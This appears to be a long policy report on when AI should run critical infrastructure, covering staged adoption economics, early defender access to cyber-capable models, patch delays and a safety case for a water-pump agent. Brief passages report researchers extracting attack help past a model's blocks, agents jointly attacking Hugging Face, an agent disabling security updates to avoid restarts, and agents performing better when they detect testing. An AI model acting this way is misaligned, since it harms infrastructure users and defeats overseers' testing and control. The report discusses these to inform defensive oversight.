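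In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) argues that the case for delay depends on the assumption that harms can be discovered without real use. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which only real use reveals harm. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

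Suppose that full use of a technology brings benefits of 1 in each period but does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and that there is a 35 per cent chance that it is. Use in the first period loses 0.4 on average, so nobody should adopt if use revealed nothing about the harm. But full use is certain to reveal any harm, and society can then stop. There is a 65 per cent chance that society finds no harm and gains 1 in the second period. If later benefits count for nine tenths as much, that chance is worth 0.59 today. The expected gain over both periods is almost 0.2, so society should adopt quickly to find out whether the technology is harmful.

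If society can't reverse adoption, learning by use makes the answer less extreme. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt everywhere, while one who learns by use should start with about 69 per cent of the economy. With a 26 per cent chance, the first would adopt nowhere and the second should start with about 47 per cent. (These figures come from working through Gans's payoffs, because some of the formulas printed in his January 2024 manuscript contain slips.)

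The type of harm determines which kind of learning matters more. Gans thinks testing before release works well for physical products and medical treatments, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. The cases described earlier mostly fit this. Testing beforehand was enough for the Yokkaichi controller, but the sepsis tool's faults appeared only once hospitals were using it. Misuse is different because a criminal's use of a chatbot can alert everyone to a danger, including sectors that have no chatbots.

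The assumption that people will learn about accident risks in critical infrastructure just by waiting looks weak. If no grid operator lets AI switch its lines, 20 years without an AI-caused blackout would be very little evidence about whether it is safe to start.

Gans treats the economy as a single unit, so his model doesn't show which sectors should use the technology first to learn about it. Safe and reversible uses are the obvious place to begin, but they help the dangerous sectors only if the lessons apply there too. Someone eventually has to try the technology in a dangerous setting, on a small enough scale that a failure would be survivable.

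In *The right way to regulate AI*, a syndicated article in the Oman Observer, Gans similarly calls for more small-scale experiments and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. For instance, a utility could let AI control one small district while keeping the old controls and the staff who know how to use them.

In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study such trials directly. The regulator they consider first decides whether a developer may release a product at once or must try it on a limited group of users. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the product. They mention Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting a release.

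They prefer this procedure to taxes because developers and regulators disagree about risk. Suppose a release would earn 5 and might do harm worth 100. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent, so it expects a loss of 10 and thinks the release is a mistake. The developer puts the chance at 1 per cent. Even if it must pay for all the harm it causes, it expects to pay only 1, so it goes ahead. The regulator could correct for this with a larger penalty if it knew what each developer believed, but it doesn't know that.

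(By contrast, Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making firms liable after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is a weaker deterrent when a firm is too optimistic, or can't pay for the harm.)

How much we can learn from a small trial is an open question. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the first users reveal the most. With one choice of values in their formula, if 10,000 users are sure to reveal the harm, 100 users have a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in 100. Small trials are good at catching common faults but are likely to miss rare ones, including the failures that people fear most in a power grid.

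### A limit on the speed of scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The firm can scale up over time but can't scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it bears less of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains.

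One recommended approach is to cap how far a firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap along the path it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap for later dates as evidence comes in. The firm may scale up more slowly than the cap allows. For example, a regulator might let a utility use AI switching at five substations this year, and at 20 next year if the first five have worked well.

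If the firm goes up to the cap, society gets the path that the regulator would have chosen. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, it has probably learned something worrying if it stops short of the cap, and society gains from its caution. In the model, the regulator can therefore expect to do at least as well as if it ran the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

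The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to develop safeguards, which would be a reason to go slowly even if nobody learned more about the danger.

An adjustable cap avoids the main weakness of a fixed ban, which prevents a sector from learning by using the technology. But the guarantee depends on the regulator's knowledge, since a badly informed regulator will set a bad path. The model also has a single firm, so it doesn't rank sectors or allow for competition between developers. And it assumes that the firm loses something whenever society does, which excludes Acemoglu and Lensman's example of AI-made disinformation that harms democracy but earns money for social media platforms. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

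### Large losses and bystanders

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is neutral about risk, so that a certain loss of 1 is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100. Few people would be neutral about the risk of a month without electricity. A society that dislikes large losses would probably want its most dangerous sectors to wait longer than the model suggests, especially if several of them might fail together. The published paper cites work by the economist Charles Jones in which how much AI a society should use depends heavily on its attitude to risk.

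The model also adds up each sector's damage separately. But a long power cut stops card payments, water pumps and mobile phones, so the damage figure for the grid has to include the damage to all the sectors that depend on it. Counting only damage to the grid operator's own equipment would put the grid far too early in the order.

A more basic problem is that, in the model, a sector does no damage unless it has adopted the technology. That is reasonable for a faulty controller, which can't fail in a plant that never installed it. It is much less reasonable for AI-aided cyberattacks, which Acemoglu and Lensman list among the harms they consider, because an attacker with capable AI can target a power company that uses none. The company might need AI early to find the holes in its own software, even if it should be among the last to let AI operate its breakers.

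## Does giving critical organisations access first make them safer?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave new models to selected organisations before the public, so that these organisations could find security flaws in their own software before attackers did. Early access has clearly helped them find flaws. It is much less certain that it has made critical infrastructure safer, because most of the known flaws were still unpatched at the last count, and utilities are slow to install patches.

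### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that let attackers break in. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

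The first group was therefore mostly technology companies. Power, water, health care and communications were barely represented until 2 June, when Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many of these were vendors whose software other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Most infrastructure operators either got access eight weeks after the software makers or waited for their vendors to fix the software.

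These organisations received AI to inspect software, not to run equipment. A water company can give the model a copy of its control software, ask for a list of flaws and have an engineer check each one. None of this requires connecting the model to a pump. The risk to the plant comes later, when someone installs a repair, because a faulty one can stop a working controller.

### Who counted the 10,000 flaws

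Anthropic announced on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The total combines the partners' own counts (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic withheld most of the details to avoid helping attackers. The internet company Cloudflare, one of the few partners with a published figure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

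The evidence is better for open-source software, the freely shared code inside many commercial products. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them serious. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were both real and serious. If 62 per cent of the partners' total also held up, about 6,200 serious flaws would remain, though the partners may already have removed the errors.

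The people who maintain the software rated fewer of the flaws as serious than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security risk, and one was a real vulnerability.

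Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of its findings are real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than repaired ones (202). But those 247 are only 9 per cent of the ledger's 2,736 entries, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim. Most of the other entries are still open, so that share could rise.

The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic is asking people to trust it. Two results that Anthropic cites count against his first point. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as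 many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Schneier's objection about trust still holds, at least for the partners' total.

### How many flaws have been repaired

| Published | What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious flaws in partners' software | More than 10,000 | No total given |
| 22 May | Serious flaws reported to open-source projects | 530 | 75 |
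| 22 May | All flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 97 |
| About five months in | Flaws in Anthropic's ledger, excluding those not yet reported | About 2,500 | 202 in the ledger; 421 on the dashboard |
| 6 October | Verified flaws from partners and Anthropic's open-source scans | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 patches |

Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, relayed the dashboard's count of 97 repairs among 1,596 reports. The May figures were low partly because most open-source projects were still within the period when flaws are kept secret. By convention, this lasts 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. Anthropic had probably also missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Serious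 flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

By the time of Garrity's check, Claude models had produced 26,153 findings, and Anthropic had told maintainers about only a tenth of them. Garrity points out that less than 1 per cent of all the findings had been fixed, but that figure includes flaws maintainers hadn't been told about. Of the flaws they knew about, maintainers had fixed about 8 per cent according to the ledger, or 17 per cent according to the dashboard, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Much of the delay therefore came before repair, while people checked whether each finding was real.

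The totals then grew enormously. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) puts the number of patches at over 9,300, or about 7 for every 100 flaws. (One patch can repair several flaws, so the share repaired may be higher.)

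These figures come from only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Thirty-three is about a sixth of the roughly 200 partners, so that estimate would make sense if the others found nearly as much. The others may have found less, since organisations with impressive results have more reason to report them.

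On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". A vendor's patch protects an operator only after the operator installs it, and none of the published counts shows how many fixes power stations or waterworks have installed.

### Sixty-three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to customers worldwide on 9 June, 63 days after Glasswing began. That is plenty of time for a browser maker, which can send a patch to most of its users within days, but not for an electricity company. Hitachi (2026), which makes control systems and joined Glasswing in June, explains that operators find it hard to shut systems down to install patches because infrastructure can't tolerate long downtime.

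The security standard for the North American power grid gives a rough idea of how long patching can take. For its more important systems, a utility must check for new patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install them or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. Together, the two periods can last 70 days, a week longer than the gap between the two releases, and they start only once a patch exists.

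Suppose a vendor in the first group uses Mythos to scan a substation controller's software and finds a serious flaw on 27 April. The vendor takes ten days to confirm the flaw and two weeks to write a patch, which it publishes on 21 May. A utility that uses all the time allowed finishes assessing the patch on 25 June and installs it on 30 July, 114 days after Glasswing began. By convention, details of the flaw may become public around 5 July, so attackers could have more than three weeks to use them against that utility. If the vendor had joined on 2 June and worked at the same speed, the utility would have installed the patch in late September.

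However, Fable blocked many requests about cyberattacks, though imperfectly. (*Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that Amazon researchers got information from Fable about how to conduct an attack, that the US government restricted the model on 12 June, and that it returned on 1 July with more blocks.) The date when attackers get a similar model without safeguards therefore matters more than Fable's release. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. If so, the first partners had a head start of 8 to 14 months. Many plants will have a maintenance shutdown in that time, but an American nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months between refuelling shutdowns.

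More patches can even leave a slow operator worse off for a while. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch repaired, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security equipment, issued over five times as many patches as usual in one release. Suppose a small water company's only technician installs 20 patches a month and spends two hours on each. If all the company's vendors issued five times as many patches, her monthly work would grow from 40 hours to 200, more than a full-time job.

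Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular expects new warnings to arrive "faster than your change windows were built to handle" (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026). A change window is a period when staff may alter a running system. For an operator with few change windows, stronger login requirements, good logs and tighter network settings may help more. Anthropic recommends such measures because they work even when a patch is late.

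Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, comes closer to addressing the operators' problem. It gives models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect utilities, including Dragos, Rockwell Automation and Hitachi. But Sabin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it's unclear how these companies will test and install repairs without disrupting the utilities, or who will pay for the computing.

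### Astra and Argon

OpenAI and Google also gave defenders access first, but on different terms. The table compares the three releases.

| Model | First outside users | Public access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from 7 April; about 150 more announced on 2 June | None to this model; Claude Fable 5 followed the launch by 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations from 3 September | Paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days, with cyber restrictions |
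| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders from 30 September | Planned, with no date at launch |

OpenAI gave defenders almost no head start with Astra. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company promised the model to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, notes that OpenAI had paused the model only a month earlier. OpenAI mainly withheld certain abilities from the public, whose version refuses advanced cyber requests.

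Vetted users can get fewer refusals from OpenAI's models through Daybreak, the company's programme for defenders. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes the programme's two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained to find flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

Google's approach to Argon was closer to Anthropic's. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model went first to selected members of Google's Fairwind programme. Fairwind already had over 650 members, including governments and infrastructure operators, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Members must use phishing-resistant logins and allow only their own security teams to have access. Google plans to offer Argon next to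 paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive consumer plan. In an early demonstration, Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals in several countries use. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports Google's claim that earlier leading models had missed the flaw.

On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find flaws, develop fixes and stay within the limits researchers set. OpenAI used the model on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues for $1.2 million, about $1,270 each. CyberScoop reported that all the flaws had been patched. If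 AI can supply a good patch with each report, maintainers have less work, but a utility still has to test and install the patch.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI had tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

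OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions. Each version was open to everyone, so no group of defenders had months to prepare with the strongest one, although OpenAI shared it with a few research partners who studied misuse and detection. The delay also depended on nobody else building an equivalent model. In August 2019, two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Early access to Mythos has the same weakness, since Anthropic predicts that rivals will soon match it.

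### Who is left out, and who decides

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, while Glasswing had about 200 partners of all kinds worldwide. Vendors' repairs can still reach small utilities that have never heard of the project. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that smaller public bodies could also apply to Anthropic for up to $100,000 in credits each, though 150 grants of that size would use up the fund. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme whose basic tier, Defense Access, accepts operators of any size. NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* gives regional hospitals and municipal utilities as examples. These measures answer much of the objection about access, but a utility with one technician still has nobody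 to install the patches.

Another complaint is that early access favours companies that are already powerful. The launch partners include the largest cloud providers and two big security firms, which compete with companies that had to wait. Mythos can write software as well as inspect it, so partners could also use it to develop their own products. In Anthropic's defence, many people depend on these companies' software, so leaving them out would have protected far fewer. Google's rule that only internal security teams may use Fairwind would limit the commercial benefit, if Google can enforce it. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this advantage. The AI developers benefit too, and Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move".

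Anthropic also decided, largely in private, whom to protect first. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* repeats a Financial Times list of countries in the June expansion, most of them rich American allies, and says Anthropic declined to name the countries or organisations. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries* (2026) names a few members, including Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Secrecy may protect partners that have thousands of unrepaired flaws, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose sensibly.

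The US government now helps vet applicants for the least restricted tier, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight software. This makes the choice of who gets access more accountable to Americans, but not to organisations abroad, such as a hospital in Lyon. The order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a stronger model, Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was open only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, so Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 that day but kept Anthropic's other models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

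Wider access also creates more chances for a leak. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. The model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can close a stolen account, but it has to notice the theft first. Some security researchers think restricting defenders too much is the greater mistake. TechCrunch reported their complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

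Anthropic uses access tiers to try to balance these risks. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multi-stage cyber operations, with 50 attempts under each tier's settings. The model succeeded in none with the public safeguards, 4 with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access, which is for authorised simulated attacks. A stolen Defense Access account would therefore be much less useful to an attacker than a stolen Red Team Access account. If those results hold outside the test, Anthropic can give thousands of small utilities Defense Access at far less risk than giving them access to all of the model's abilities.

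## What should be checked before AI runs something critical?

Before an AI system runs a pump or a power line, its operator needs evidence that it is safe for that job at that site. A developer's general tests don't provide this. In some industries, engineers gather such evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and place. Government agencies recommend many of the same checks for AI, but their advice is voluntary, and the EU has postponed its main legal requirements until December 2027 or later.

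A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this system will not leave any street without safe water more often than the present controls do", then breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. One weakness is that the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. After a British Nimrod aircraft exploded in the air in 2006, an official review found that its safety case had been little more than paperwork.

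### A pump agent for a small town

Suppose a water company serves a town of 40,000 people. Its three pumps lift treated water to a covered tank on a hill, and the water runs down to the town by gravity. The tank holds 6,000 cubic metres, about a day's supply. The pumps follow a fixed rule, starting when the tank falls to 60 per cent full and stopping at 90 per cent.

A vendor offers the company an agent, built on a language model, that would decide every 15 minutes which pumps to run. It would use the tank level, the price of electricity, the weather forecast and the staff's maintenance notes. The vendor expects it to cut the company's $100,000 electricity bill by 12 per cent.

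CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. A timer that ran the pumps at night, when power is cheap, might save 8 per cent. The agent would then be worth only $4,000 a year more than the timer. If the company still wants the agent, it can gather its evidence in ten steps:

1. Hazard analysis
2. Operating limits
3. Testing on local data
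4. Independent review
5. A trial in which the agent only advises
6. Limited rollout
7. Human approval of irreversible actions
8. A tested manual fallback
9. Monitoring
10. Re-testing after changes

Human approval and the manual fallback come late in the list, but the company needs both in place before it gives the agent any control.

### Hazards and operating limits

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause harm. For agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous interactions as well as broken parts. The team doing the analysis lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as contaminated water or a burst main, and draws a diagram of who or what controls each piece of equipment. It then considers four ways each command could be dangerous. The table lists these for the command to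 run pump 2.

| What goes wrong with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when the town needs water | The tank runs dry |
| The agent gives it at the wrong moment | The pump injures someone who is repairing it |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or out of order | Two pumps start together and the surge bursts an old main |
| The pump runs for too long or too short a time | The tank overflows, or is half empty at breakfast |

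Next, the team looks for causes. The tank could run dry because a stuck sensor shows it as 80 per cent full, or because the agent is waiting for cheaper electricity. (The Australian centre and its partners describe a similar fault, in which an agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts.) An empty tank can also make people ill, since dirty groundwater may seep into leaky pipes when the pressure drops. STPA doesn't show how likely any of this is. The team may also miss a hazard that none of its members has met, so it would help to invite the repair crew and the fire brigade.

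The company can then set operating limits that keep the agent to conditions in which it will have evidence that the agent works. It might let the agent run the pumps only while the tank is between 40 and 90 per cent full, two separate level sensors agree, and there is no fire, burst main or repair under way. At 40 per cent, the tank holds six hours' supply at the busiest time of day, which gives staff time to act. An ordinary controller should enforce these limits and return the pumps to the old fixed rule whenever conditions fall outside them.

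The agent can still do harm within the limits. If it kept the tank at 85 per cent all week, the level would be normal, but some of the water could sit long enough to lose its chlorine.

### Testing and independent review

The company should test the agent on its own records, because good results in a flat city with no hill tank would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform in this town. CISA and its partners recommend testing first in simple simulations, then on realistic test equipment, and only then on the live plant. The company could replay two years of demand in a simulator. It should run each day several times, since the agent's answers can vary.

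These tests can show how the agent handles conditions in the records. But an event that happens once in 20 years has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in two years of data, so the engineers also have to simulate frosts, floods and failed sensors. Even then, an agent that can tell a test from real use may perform better in the test. The Australian centre and its partners also warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests.

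Someone who gains nothing from the project should then check the evidence. This reviewer could choose which days to replay, add hazards to the list and try to mislead the agent with a false maintenance note. An outsider may notice mistakes that the people who prepared the evidence missed. But a reviewer can't make up for data that nobody collected, and one who relies on the vendor's description of the model is hardly independent of the vendor.

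### Advice first, then one pump

For the next three months, the agent recommends settings while the staff keep running the pumps. This stage suits the kind of design that CISA and its partners prefer, in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. The agent makes 8,640 recommendations in 90 days. If none of them is dangerous, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous recommendations is below about 1 in 2,900. That would still allow up to 12 dangerous decisions in a year of continuous control. The company also learns little about winter from a summer trial, and when staff ignore a bad recommendation, it can't see what the agent would have done next.

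The company then lets the agent run one of the three pumps on weekdays, while an engineer is on site. The Australian centre and its partners call this graduated autonomy, which means the operator widens an agent's powers as evidence comes in and narrows them after failures. The company should write down beforehand what counts as success, such as two months within the operating limits and a bigger saving than a timer would give.

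This limited rollout shows for the first time how the agent handles the results of its own actions, but not whether it can manage all three pumps. While it controls only one, it can't start two together, and the other pumps can usually make up for its mistakes.

### Approval and manual control

Some actions should need a person's approval no matter how well the agent has performed. If a pump starts by mistake, staff can stop it a minute later, but a drained tank takes hours to refill, and nobody can take back contaminated water once people have drunk it. So an engineer should approve any action that would drain the tank or cut off a district. The Australian centre and its partners say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, not the agent.

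Approval limits the damage from a bad decision, but it is poor evidence that the agent makes good ones. It works only if the engineer has enough time and her own source of information. If she sees only the agent's summary, she can judge little more than whether it is plausible.

The company also has to be able to run the pumps without the agent. One evening, a manager could switch it off without warning and have the staff on duty run the network by hand until morning. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill" before agents get any access to a company's systems. The company orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped and can no longer reach anything. It should drill them together, because agents may do things as a group that they wouldn't do alone. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took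 part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although they were meant to work separately. (OpenAI says that these were research systems with reduced safeguards.)

A successful drill shows that the people who took part could take over that night. If the two employees who know the manual controls best retire, the company needs another drill.

### Monitoring and re-testing

Once the agent is running, the company should log every reading, decision and command somewhere the agent can't alter. Monitoring can reveal a slow decline in performance, for instance after a new housing estate changes when people use water, but it usually misses harms that nobody measures, such as stale water in a tank without a chlorine sensor.

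Alarms also help only if staff believe them, so CISA and its partners advise operators to compare false alarms with real faults. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the pump agent's decisions, it will raise about 350 false alarms a year. If the agent makes four real mistakes in that time, about 99 per cent of the alarms will be false, and staff will probably stop checking them within a few months.

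A change to the agent or the network can invalidate earlier test results. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, or the company replaces a pump, the company should repeat the local tests and return the agent to its advisory role for a few weeks. It should also keep the old model in case the new one is worse. The company has to judge how much testing to repeat, because it's hard to tell how much of a learned model's behaviour a change affects. If the vendor updates the model every month and re-testing takes six weeks, the company will never be running a version it has fully tested, so its contract has to let it delay updates.

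### Why functional-safety methods fit learned systems badly

Functional safety engineering deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, which IEC 61511 adapts to process plants. Engineers first specify a safety function, such as "if the tank falls to 30 per cent, start the standby pump within a minute". They decide how reliable that function must be, on a four-level scale. Then they trace the requirement through the design, code and tests, so that a reviewer can find the part of the program that carries it out.

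A learned system has no such part. Its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training, often billions of them, and nobody has specified what it should do for every input. Testing can't easily make up for this. For equipment in continuous use, the second of the four levels allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The company would need three million hours of testing, or about 340 years, without a dangerous failure to be 95 per cent confident of meeting that limit from testing alone.

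IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest safety integrity levels. CISA and its partners say that existing AI standards are mostly for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards plants require. They also say it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

The usual solution is to keep the safety function out of the AI, as Google and the Yokkaichi plant did. In the town, a simple float switch could start the standby pump when the tank fell to 30 per cent, whatever the agent was doing. The safety case against the tank running empty could then rest mostly on the switch, which engineers know how to assess. This works only for dangers that they can specify in advance.

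The agent's behaviour also affects how often the company has to rely on the switch. Suppose the switch fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If it is needed once a year, it will fail about once a century. If the agent saves money by letting the tank fall low enough to need the switch every week, the switch will fail about once every two years.

### Where the official advice would leave the pump agent

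The official advice would probably keep the agent in its advisory role. CISA and its partners, in their December 2025 principles for operational technology, tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and they almost rule out language models for safety decisions. The Australian centre and its partners, in their May 2026 guidance, limit agents to low-risk tasks, call for incremental deployment, and refer plant operators to the December principles.

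The company could argue that scheduling pumps is a low-risk task as long as float switches prevent the worst outcomes. It would have to show that the switches cover every serious hazard, but they do nothing about stale water. A purpose-built controller that reads no text, like the one at Yokkaichi, would be easier to defend.

Both sets of advice are more specific about what to check than about how much evidence is enough. CISA and its partners say an AI system should move to the live plant only after "sufficient testing" elsewhere, which leaves the operator to decide what is sufficient.

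### What the law requires

Operators don't have to follow this advice, and CISA and its partners state that following their principles is voluntary. The laws that already bind operators mostly require results rather than particular methods. For example, a water company must supply safe water whether a person, a timer or an AI runs its pumps.

The EU's AI Act will make some of the checks compulsory. It will require high-risk systems to have risk management, logs, human oversight and suitable levels of accuracy and security. These requirements were to apply to critical infrastructure from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

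| Rule | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| CISA principles for operational technology | Advice | December 2025 |
| Australian-led guidance on agents | Advice | May 2026 |
| EU duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | Law | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including some in critical infrastructure | Law | 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Law | 2 August 2028 |

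The EU's AI Act counts AI in infrastructure as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" of digital infrastructure, road traffic management, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, according to the law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, calls this category a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, its summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines.

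It is unclear whether the pump agent would count as a safety component. Under the new regulation, a safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure endangers people or property. A system meant only to improve performance or automate work has no safety purpose, so the vendor could say its agent merely saves electricity. But a failure could let dirty water into the pipes, which seems to meet the second part of the definition. The Commission's guidelines may eventually settle such cases, but the draft dates from May 2026, before the new definition became law.

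Even if the agent is high-risk, the Act lets makers of infrastructure systems assess their own products, so independent review would still be optional. The Act also exempts designs that are already in use when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that sells one pump agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new duties. This gives vendors a reason to sell their designs before the duties begin and to avoid later improvements that might count as significant changes.

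### What if an operator can't afford all this?

Full assurance could cost a small operator more than the AI saves. If the ten steps cost the town's water company $150,000 and the AI saves $12,000 a year, the company would need more than 12 years to recover the money. A company with 25 times as many customers and the same assurance bill would need six months. Strict requirements could therefore mean that only large utilities can afford to use AI. Delay can also do harm. If the present controls cause four losses of pressure a year and the agent would cause only one, the town has three more losses of pressure for each year of testing.

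*Managing the AI Future* (Aqrawi-Whitcomb, 2026) describes a similar problem for public bodies under strain, such as those in Iraq and its Kurdistan Region. These bodies may gain the most from AI because their staff are stretched, but they often lack the auditors and security testers that rich governments employ. Heavy requirements can also exclude local firms, or create paperwork without protecting anyone.

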